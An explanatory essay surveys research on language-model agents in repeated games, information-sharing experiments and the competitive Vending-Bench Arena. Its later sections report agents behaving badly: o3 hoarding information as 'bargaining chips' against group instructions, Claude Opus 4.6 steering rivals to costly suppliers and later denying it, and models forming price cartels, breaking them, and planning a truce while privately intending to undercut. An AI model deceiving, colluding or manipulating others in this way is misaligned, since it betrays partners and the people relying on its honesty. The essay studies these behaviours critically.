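In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, the prompt gave the payoffs, the results so far and two options called F and J, and GPT-4 answered with one letter. One of its partners was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine of those rounds. It did the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or gave the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

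GPT-4 may have been retaliating, but a purely selfish player would have made the same moves. The program cooperated from the second round on, whatever GPT-4 did. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against it for the remaining nine rounds earns 45 points, while cooperating earns 27. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which was the highest-scoring choice.

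GPT-4 was more lenient when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In that case, it started cooperating again in round 3, although defecting would have earned it more. A defection that may be an accident is weaker evidence that the partner will defect again, which is also why generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections.

These results are close to single observations, because the researchers set GPT-4 to give its most likely answer every time. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found a similar pattern in five-round games between GPT players, which rarely cooperated again after both had defected in the same round. Two players told to care about fairness cooperated almost 100% of the time, but the rate fell below 20% when one of them was selfish.

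*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested other models of that period, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and all three cooperated more than people do in the same game.

The format of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates, even when the facts of the game stay the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. They wrote this description as plain prose, a bullet list or a table, and ran 30 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with each version. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another leading model's rate by 1 point. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test how robust each claim is for each model, and claim no more than those tests support.

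Akata and colleagues addressed this only partly, since their checks varied the labels and units but not the description of the player. Comparisons are safer than absolute rates, because if two sets of games use the same prompt and differ in one respect, the wording alone can't explain a difference between them. But the wording can still hide a difference if it makes the model cooperate almost every time in both sets. The larger experiments of 2026 mostly make comparisons of this kind, and each uses a single wording.

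### A betrayal and an apology

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how an agent responds to a betrayal and then to a partner that tries to make up for it. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each chose how much of a product to make in every round. An agent that made x while its partner made y earned x(15 − x − y), so anything one agent added to its output also reduced the other's profit. This creates the same temptation as the sharing game:

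| | Agent makes | Partner makes | Agent's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are selfish | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Both cooperate | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Partner exploits the agent | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Agent retaliates | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |

Both agents started at 5. One of them cut its output in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both were making 3.75. For round 6, the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the other agent retaliated by making 5. For round 7, they cut the output they controlled to 2.5, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

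Retaliating reduced the agent's own profit very little. When its partner made 5.625, the agent's most profitable reply was about 4.7. By making 5 instead, it lowered its own profit by 0.1 and its partner's by 1.8. Yao and colleagues interpret this as punishment, but both agents also made 5 before they began to cooperate, so the agent may just have returned to that amount.

However, the partner gave up profit to apologize, by producing only 2.5, well below its cooperative share. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have forgiven a partner that just returned to 3.75, or one that betrayed it repeatedly. It is also a single two-player run with one model. The prompt may have encouraged the response. The paper prints its cooperative prompt only for another game, and that prompt tells the agent to match an opponent that cooperates and to punish one that exploits it.

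Cooperation also weakened near the end of the game. In round 9, an agent raised its output to 4.5 while its partner was still at 3.75, and in the final round it made the choice that was most profitable for itself. But these agents, like Flood and Dresher's human players, cooperated in many rounds even though they knew which would be the last.

### How much of the past an agent sees

An agent with a long record of its partner's moves can recognise a persistent withholder, but it also keeps every old breach in view. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, measured the effect by showing agents the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds of play. They used seven openly available models, and each model played only against copies of itself. The agents knew that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, and had instructions to maximize their long-run payoff. A game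 could last 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The agents played four games:

- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs were T = 300, R = 200 and P = 100, which gives permanent retaliation a threshold of δ = 0.5.
- In the *public goods game*, three agents each have one point and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the agents split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point, but each of the others also gets half a point.
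- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two agents each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, and the agent that made it also gains 2 while the other loses 2. The pair does best if both claim 5, but an agent can earn 6 by claiming 4 against a partner that claims 5.
- In the *trust game*, one agent decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate. If the second agent keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

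The table shows how often agents cooperated in some of these combinations.

| Game and model | 0 rounds shown | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 50% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
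| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 45% | 32% | 10% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 98% |

Agents that saw no history could not retaliate, and most of them cooperated little. Cooperation was usually highest when agents saw one to five past rounds. As the record grew longer, cooperation stayed high in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues count the other 18 as declines, though some were small. For instance, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game fell only from 38% with two rounds shown to 35% with 80.

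In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round once they could see at least one earlier round. These games can't show how those five respond to defection, because there was hardly any.

Liu and colleagues attribute the declines to how long defections stay in the prompt. Occasionally an agent defects and its partner retaliates. If the record is short, both moves soon drop out of the prompt and the agents can start afresh. A long record keeps the moves there for dozens of rounds, and the agents come to treat defection as the established pattern. In one trust game, with two rounds in its prompt, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperating to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds, it chose in round 256 to keep copying a partner that always defected.

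In a public goods game with 20 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B decided to contribute only after both of its partners had contributed in the same round. If three copies of a model all adopt that rule, none of them will ever contribute again. BitTorrent uses trial uploads to prevent this kind of deadlock. Retaliation in this game also hurts the third agent, which may have done nothing wrong, so punishments may spread more easily than between two players.

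The reasoning the models wrote before each move changed in a way that fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 of these texts. With longer records, words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent as before, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Word counts can't show whether the change in reasoning caused the defections, so the researchers also ran several experiments.

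The clearest of these experiments kept the length of the record fixed and changed its content. In the trust game, agents saw 80 rounds, but the researchers had replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, though it recovered less when the researchers left in more of the real rounds. The decline therefore comes from the content of the record, not the length of the prompt.

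Another experiment paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short record cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, that agent was always Player 1, and the two roles in this game have different payoffs, so part of the gap may come from the role. In the public goods game, where payoffs don't differ by role, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short record cooperated 33 points more often than its two partners with long ones.

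Liu and colleagues also found that long records generally affected cooperation less when agents decided without reasoning first. With a record of 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game moves when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't. The effect isn't consistent, though. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 53% of moves with reasoning and in none without it.

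Finally, they trained Mistral-7B further on reasoning from the public goods game that focused on future gains. With 80 rounds in view, the retrained model cooperated in at least 95% of moves in all four games, three of which were not in its training. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may mainly have learned to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, so the experiment would not reveal whether it cooperates no matter what the other player does, which would make it easy to exploit.

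The prisoner's dilemma may also be a poor test because models' training data contains so much about it. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being told its name. When the researchers altered the payoffs, GPT-4o's reasoning still assumed, as in the standard story, that a lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator gets the longest sentence. The change did affect its choices, though. It had never defected in the first round of the standard game, but it did so in 35% of the altered games when it reasoned first and in 70% when it didn't.

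Liu and colleagues' models may have cooperated more steadily in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games because they were familiar with it. The researchers favour a different explanation, that a model keeps cooperating in games whose payoffs it understands. Either way, most of the declines in cooperation occurred in the other three games, so they don't depend on the prisoner's dilemma. A model can also apply a rule it learned from textbooks to real decisions if it recognises the situation, but a price list with one supplier missing looks much less like a prisoner's dilemma than a table of payoffs does.

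### Mediators, contracts and changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They used the same four kinds of game and six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The players' instructions were to maximize their own points. When they met only once and had no special arrangement, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The four arrangements were:

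- *Repetition*: Agents play the same partners again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: Agents change partners at random after every round, but see what the new partner did in its last three games. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation*: Agents can let a mediator choose their move. The mediator follows a published rule, and its choice depends on who else has delegated.
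- *Contracts*: Agents agree in advance on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a rule or a contract, and the agents then voted on which one to use.

The sharing game shows why a mediator can help. Suppose the mediator shares for both agents if both delegate to it, and withholds for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never the worse choice. If the parts agent delegates, the price agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 0 by deciding for itself. If the parts agent doesn't delegate and the price agent does, the mediator withholds for the price agent, which is the best the price agent could have done by itself.

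A contract can achieve the same with a fine. Suppose any agent that withholds must pay its partner 2. Withholding from a sharing partner then earns 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from sharing. Sharing with a withholding partner earns −1 + 2 = 1, more than the 0 from withholding. Sharing is now better whatever the partner does, and the same holds for any fine above the cost of sharing, c = 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational agents if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue and the reputation system shows enough of the past. In practice, the arrangements performed very differently. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a calculation in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

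| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six players | After the better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each line-up played only three times, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on these averages rather than on individual pairings. Contracts did best in the mixed group. Mediation did worse mostly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when the group had chosen a good mediator.

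Repetition sustained cooperation less well in the mixed group, but almost perfectly once the better earners had taken over. The threat of retaliation seems to be enough to sustain cooperation when both agents understand it. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected unprovoked in the first round.

When partners changed every round, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32. In theory, a record of each agent's past behavior can replace a shared history, but if it lists only moves, other agents can't tell a cheat from an agent that defected to punish a cheat. If agent A defects against a cheat, agent B may see that defection and punish A, and agent C may then punish B.

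Agents cooperated slightly less with the fuller record, although it should fix this problem by showing whom A was punishing. It should also let agents punish a partner that keeps cooperating with known cheats and leaves others to bear the losses from retaliating. The models may handle such detailed histories badly, which would fit Liu and colleagues' results with long records.

Under the reputation system, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent had little to gain by earning a good record. When the partner had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues describe the older models in *Nicer Than Humans* as especially forgiving, so leniency is not a fixed trait of language models.

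The Gemini players earned the most when games were repeated, and GPT-4o earned the least. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14. A score above 1 is possible because contracts move points from one player to another.

Contracts and mediators also depend on conditions that these games guarantee. For a contract to work, someone must notice the withholding, as with the Diplomacy contracts, and be able to make the withholder pay its fine. A mediator that sends the components itself removes the temptation to hold one back at the last moment, but the price agent could still give it an incomplete list.

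Games with a table of payoffs may not predict what agents do at work, because agents in these games know what each move is worth, choose from a few options, and see every move their partners make. Tewolde and colleagues leave longer games and agents built for particular tasks to future research. But the simplicity of these games helps researchers tell whether a model that understands the game gained by defecting, whereas a broken promise in Diplomacy may be a badly written order.

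The most doubtful of these conditions is that agents see every move, because withholding often goes unseen. When Yao and colleagues ran their production game with more than two agents, the agents cooperated as long as they could see how much each of the others produced. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and didn't learn to cooperate, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own profits.

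## Language models that withhold information when sharing is free

In most of the games so far, an agent gains something by withholding. If an agent loses nothing by sharing (c = 0 in the sharing game), it gets 4 when its partner shares and 0 when its partner doesn't, whatever it does itself. Withholding then gains it nothing even in a single round, so no threat is needed to deter it from withholding. An agent instructed to help the group has only reasons to share.

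Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game like this for language models. The best model completed 79% of the tasks that full cooperation would have allowed, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 17%.

### A game with free sharing

Ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data". Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four randomly chosen pieces, most of which other agents hold at first. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, and a public directory shows which agents hold each piece.

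A task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and sending a piece of information earns nothing. But every agent is instructed to maximize the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. An agent can also send a piece with a false value, which halves the revenue from any task that uses it, and only the recipient bears that loss.

To find out how much ten fully cooperative agents could achieve, the researchers wrote a simple program that requests each missing piece from every agent holding it, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it can. Agents request pieces in one round and finish the tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a game. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread during the game, so agents sometimes already held what a new task needed.

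### Unwilling or unable

A group can fall short of this ceiling because its agents don't answer requests, or because they ask for the wrong pieces or forget to submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness from incompetence by automating one half of the exchange at a time:

- With *automated requests*, the system asks the holders for every missing piece in every round. Agents decide only what to send and when to submit, so low output suggests that they are unwilling to share.
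- With *automated fulfilment*, the system truthfully answers every request. Agents decide only what to ask for and when to submit, so low output suggests incompetence.

The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Ordinary game | Automated requests | Automated fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
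| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Automating the requests did not improve o3's performance, but automating the answers brought it close to the maximum, so o3 was clearly able to ask for what it needed and submit its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually sent the information the system requested but was bad at requesting information itself.

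Withholding can't explain all of the shortfall under automated requests, because agents still had to submit their own tasks. In this condition, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already held all four required pieces, compared with 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yadav and colleagues' claim that any shortfall here comes from withholding, delay or false values is therefore too strong.

The result for o3-mini is even harder to explain as unwillingness. Its output fell by two thirds when the system made requests automatically, and GPT-5-mini's fell by half. An agent that simply refuses to share should do no worse when its partners ask for more. The o3-mini agents sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests in the ordinary game, but 77 when requests were automated. Perhaps they lost track of requests that the system repeated every round, or gave them less weight than messages from other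 agents. Yadav and colleagues partly allow for this possibility when they write that such agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send information.

This also weakens the claim in the paper's title. The main example of a more capable model cooperating less is o3, which did much worse than o3-mini in the ordinary game. Across the eight models, output was almost uncorrelated with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes (r = 0.16). But eight models are too few to rule out a strong positive or negative correlation.

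The evidence that o3 completes far fewer tasks than possible is stronger. In games of 10 rounds, o3 completed 15 of 100 possible tasks, and in games of 30 rounds, it completed 80 of 314. With 20 agents instead of 10, it completed 73 of 400.

### Bargaining chips

The best evidence that o3 sometimes withheld information on purpose comes from the "private thoughts" that the prompt required agents to write with every move. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding, leverage, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a certain piece "will be a great bargaining chip".

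Searching for phrases is a crude method, since a word like "leverage" can have nothing to do with bargaining, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Still, the difference between 39% and zero is too large to dismiss. The same search found bargaining language in only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts, even though the runs they came from averaged only 27 tasks.

Withholding by o3 can be called strategic even if it had nothing to gain, because o3 may have wrongly expected to benefit. Whether it was wrong depends on its partners. If they send everything it asks for, withholding gains it nothing, but if they send pieces of information only in exchange for others, it can bargain with a piece until it gives that piece away. Each o3 agent played against nine copies of itself, so its partners probably did want something in return.

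Even so, bargaining worked badly for all of them. If two agents each wait for the other to send first, neither gets anything, as with two BitTorrent peers without trial uploads. When they do trade, two rounds of haggling only delay the task. The o3 agents were instructed to maximize the group's revenue rather than their own, but they completed an average of only 3.4 tasks each over 20 rounds, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 16.1.

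Some of the haggling may also have come from misunderstanding the game. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but senders always keep their copies. This rule isn't in the prompt that Yadav and colleagues published, although an agent could work it out from its own list of pieces. The "great bargaining chip" was a piece with a value of 100. That number was just the piece's data and didn't make it more useful than any other piece, but o3 may have taken it for a price. Yadav and colleagues say that the models came up with market language without any financial framing. Yet the prompt included a board, visible to all the agents, that listed each one's revenue in dollars, which might well suggest a contest.

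An example in the paper's appendix suggests how conditional sharing could spread from one agent to another. It shows everything that one agent, run by an unnamed model, could see in round 12. The agent had promised to send one partner a piece "right away". Another partner had answered the agent's request by naming a piece it wanted in return, and the agent had agreed to the exchange. When a third partner urgently asked for a piece, the agent replied, "What can you offer in exchange?" By then, others were publicly offering trades, and the partner that had received the first piece had stopped answering.

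This is one example, and the agent had written earlier that it would trade its spare pieces, so it may not have learned bargaining from its partners. The experiment found a lot of withholding, but Yadav and colleagues did not measure whether agents were less likely to help a partner that had refused them, so it can't show how much of the withholding was retaliation.

The experiment also doesn't show how a bargainer would do among agents that share freely, because every group consisted of copies of one model. Copies of a model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A single o3 agent among nine Gemini 2.5 Pro agents would probably have received most of what it asked for, and the group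 would have lost only the information that o3 withheld.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three ways to raise output:

- *Explicit instructions* told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- A *sharing bonus* paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it truthfully sent.
- *Limited visibility* hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts.

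The table gives the average number of tasks completed in a game, out of a possible 204.

| Model | No change | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
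| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7%, though only to about half the ceiling. A bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to share, but it also makes it clear to a confused agent that it is supposed to send pieces, so the increase may not be further evidence that o3 had been unwilling. The number of pieces o3 sent per 100 requests rose surprisingly little, from 60 to 69, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

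Of the three models that the automation test in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* identified as unwilling, only o3 gained more from a small bonus than from clear instructions. GPT-5-mini's output doubled with the instructions. Yadav and colleagues explain this by counting it among the models limited by competence, although they had earlier classed it as unwilling. A summary of the paper for general readers draws a clearer line than these results support. It describes instructions as the fix for models that struggle to act and the bonus as the fix for models that hold back.

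Limited visibility had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini completed twice as many tasks, but from a very low base. Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer, though its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. Since the researchers hid three things at once, it isn't clear which mattered. The gains for some models fit the idea that a board showing everyone's revenue encourages agents to compete.

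A sharing bonus has an advantage over retaliation because whoever pays it only has to check what arrives, while an agent has to notice withholding before it can retaliate. If the price agent earned a bonus for every supplier on its list, leaving one off would cost it money even if the parts agent never found out. Like the fine in a contract, the bonus has to exceed the cost of sharing, so any amount is enough when sharing is free. Someone also has to check that the components are genuine and useful. The system in this experiment knew every true value and ignored duplicates, but without such checks, a price agent paid for each supplier might fill its list with suppliers nobody wants.

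The bonus can also add up to 40% of a task's revenue, since it is 10% for each piece and a task needs four pieces. For o3, the extra tasks were still worth more than the bonuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fewer than two extra tasks per game, so most of its bonuses paid for sharing it would have done anyway.

Developers could instead reward sharing during training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes three models trained with rewards for sharing, requesting and using information. All three then scored higher on average across seven collaboration tasks they had not been trained on. However, computing the rewards required a toy environment in which every fact was known, and the trained models still often failed to communicate well.

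### Facts that nobody brings up

Agents in Yadav and colleagues' game ask for the information they need by name, so their partners can hardly overlook it. In many real discussions, though, people who lack a fact don't ask for it because they don't know it exists. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts that everyone in a group knows favour a wrong choice, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members.

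Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted for one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

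Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found much the same with 15 models from four other families. On 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. One of their tasks shows why a decisive fact may stay private. Four agents must choose between three destinations:

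- All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so it looks like a poor choice.
- The way to West City is over a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below it, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- The way to East Town is through a tunnel. One agent knows that a supply truck was heading for it, and another knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck.

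Only North Hill is safe, because it still has a driveway. But each private fact looks unimportant to the agent that has it. For example, a river just below a bridge is a reason to avoid the bridge only if the agent also knows about the dam. No one tells the agents that they have different information, so they have little reason to mention such facts or to ask for others.

These agents share the same goal and none has refused a request, so they are not withholding strategically. Li and colleagues found that agents could use facts once someone mentioned them, but didn't consider what unshared facts others might have. A simple set of rules for the discussion improved the results substantially. Human groups have a similar problem. In three of the tasks, people chose correctly 38.5% of the time after a discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. The corresponding figures for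 GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

An agent may mention its fact but then vote wrongly because the others seem to agree on something else. A count of correct votes doesn't distinguish this from saying nothing, so it can make silence seem responsible for more wrong votes than it is.

A partner that sees only that a fact is missing may not be able to tell whether o3 is bargaining or just failed to mention it. Retaliating by mistake can start a cycle of punishments. Asking for the fact directly is less risky and helps distinguish the two cases, because an agent that overlooked the fact will usually supply it, while one that wants to bargain will refuse or say what it wants in return.

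### Newer models

The eight models in Yadav and colleagues' study date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. In the closest study, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Wu, Pappu and colleagues benchmarked 18 recent models. Like Yadav and colleagues, they tried to separate teamwork from ability, so they scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. Each model worked in a small team with a scripted teammate that caused a particular problem.

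In one set of tasks, the teammate has the decisive fact but doesn't realize it matters, and the model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 94%, Claude Opus 5.5 92% and GPT-6 Astra 91%. Other models did far worse, including Grok 4.7 with 24% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 9%. The results show that the best recent models can draw out a fact a partner has overlooked, but not that they would share their own facts when asked, which is where o3 failed.

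In another set of tasks, a teammate with a key fact becomes upset and withdraws, which is closer to withholding on purpose. The model has to respond to the teammate's concern and get it working with the team again. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 56%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 43%. Wu and colleagues also had a teammate push for its own preferred deal in a negotiation and threaten to leave. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal for the whole team in only 14% of these conflicts.

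## Rival vending businesses run by language models

In Vending-Bench Arena, language models run competing businesses, so each has a reason to keep its best components from the others. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' game, by contrast, worked for the same company and lost nothing by sharing. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, built the Arena as a competitive version of a single-model test.

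Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles customers' complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

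In the Arena, the vending machines stand at the same location. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. They can report a rival to management. In the July 2026 test, the models knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. Management sent an automatic reply to every report and never intervened.

The models traded components, such as stock and the names of suppliers. They also made price agreements, in which they exchanged no components and each model gave up only the chance to undercut the others. These agreements create the same temptation as the sharing game, because each model does best by undercutting the agreed price while its rivals keep to it.

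### Secret suppliers

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and according to the fan site Claude World, all three rivals agreed. Meanwhile, Opus 4.6 kept its cheap suppliers secret and steered its rivals to expensive ones, Inc. reports. Several simulated months later it denied doing so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

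The price agent in the first section did much the same when it left the cheapest supplier off its list. A false lead does more damage than an omission, because a rival that gets no answer may keep looking. Suppose Opus 4.6 pays $1 for a drink and sends a rival to a supplier that charges $1.60. At the agreed price of $2.50, Opus 4.6 makes $1.50 a drink and the rival makes 90 cents. If the agreement collapses and the price falls to $1.50, Opus 4.6 makes 50 cents and the rival loses 10 cents. The secret therefore benefits Opus 4.6 whether or not the agreement lasts. The rival is unlikely to find out and retaliate, because it can see what Opus 4.6 charges but not what it pays.

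When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 did sell it some, at mark-ups of 22–75% according to Claude World. These prices were high, but GPT-5.2 would have earned nothing from an empty machine.

### Supply as leverage

An agent that supplies its rivals can also threaten to cut them off. In June, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could control his supply and dictate his prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

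In July, Claude Opus 5 started selling wholesale without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Inc. Russia adds that the model threatened a price war if they refused.

Threatening to withhold stock works better than threatening to withhold software, because a vending machine empties and its owner has to keep buying more. The threat is weaker if the rival can buy elsewhere at a similar price. If Opus 5 sells a drink for $1.30 and the rival knows another supplier that charges $1.50, losing Opus 5's supply costs the rival 20 cents a drink. If the only other supplier it knows charges $1.90, it loses 60 cents. A model that keeps its rivals away from cheap suppliers therefore also makes them more dependent on its own supply.

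### A price floor that failed at once

The July test put Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In one run, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Press accounts give this order of events:

1. *Agreement.* Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. It promised that they would all sell out within a couple of days at a profit, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. The other two agreed.
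2. *Breach.* Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.
3. *Discovery.* Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it.
4. *Response.* The next day, Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then asked the management to punish Opus 5 with a fine or disqualification.
5. *New talks.* Opus 5 proposed that each model sell different products. It turned down another price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law. Later it offered a truce, while its private reasoning planned to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items.

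The models kept dealing with each other after the breach ended their agreement. TechFeed lists the later talks as part of the same sequence, but the test had six runs, so some of those talks may come from a different run. The models could not have separated completely in any case, because a model that stops writing to its rivals still competes with them for the same customers.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a one-cent price cut can be very profitable. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, all from the cheapest machine, or 30 from each if the prices are equal. The table shows what each model would earn per day.

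| Prices | Sol | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All charge $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

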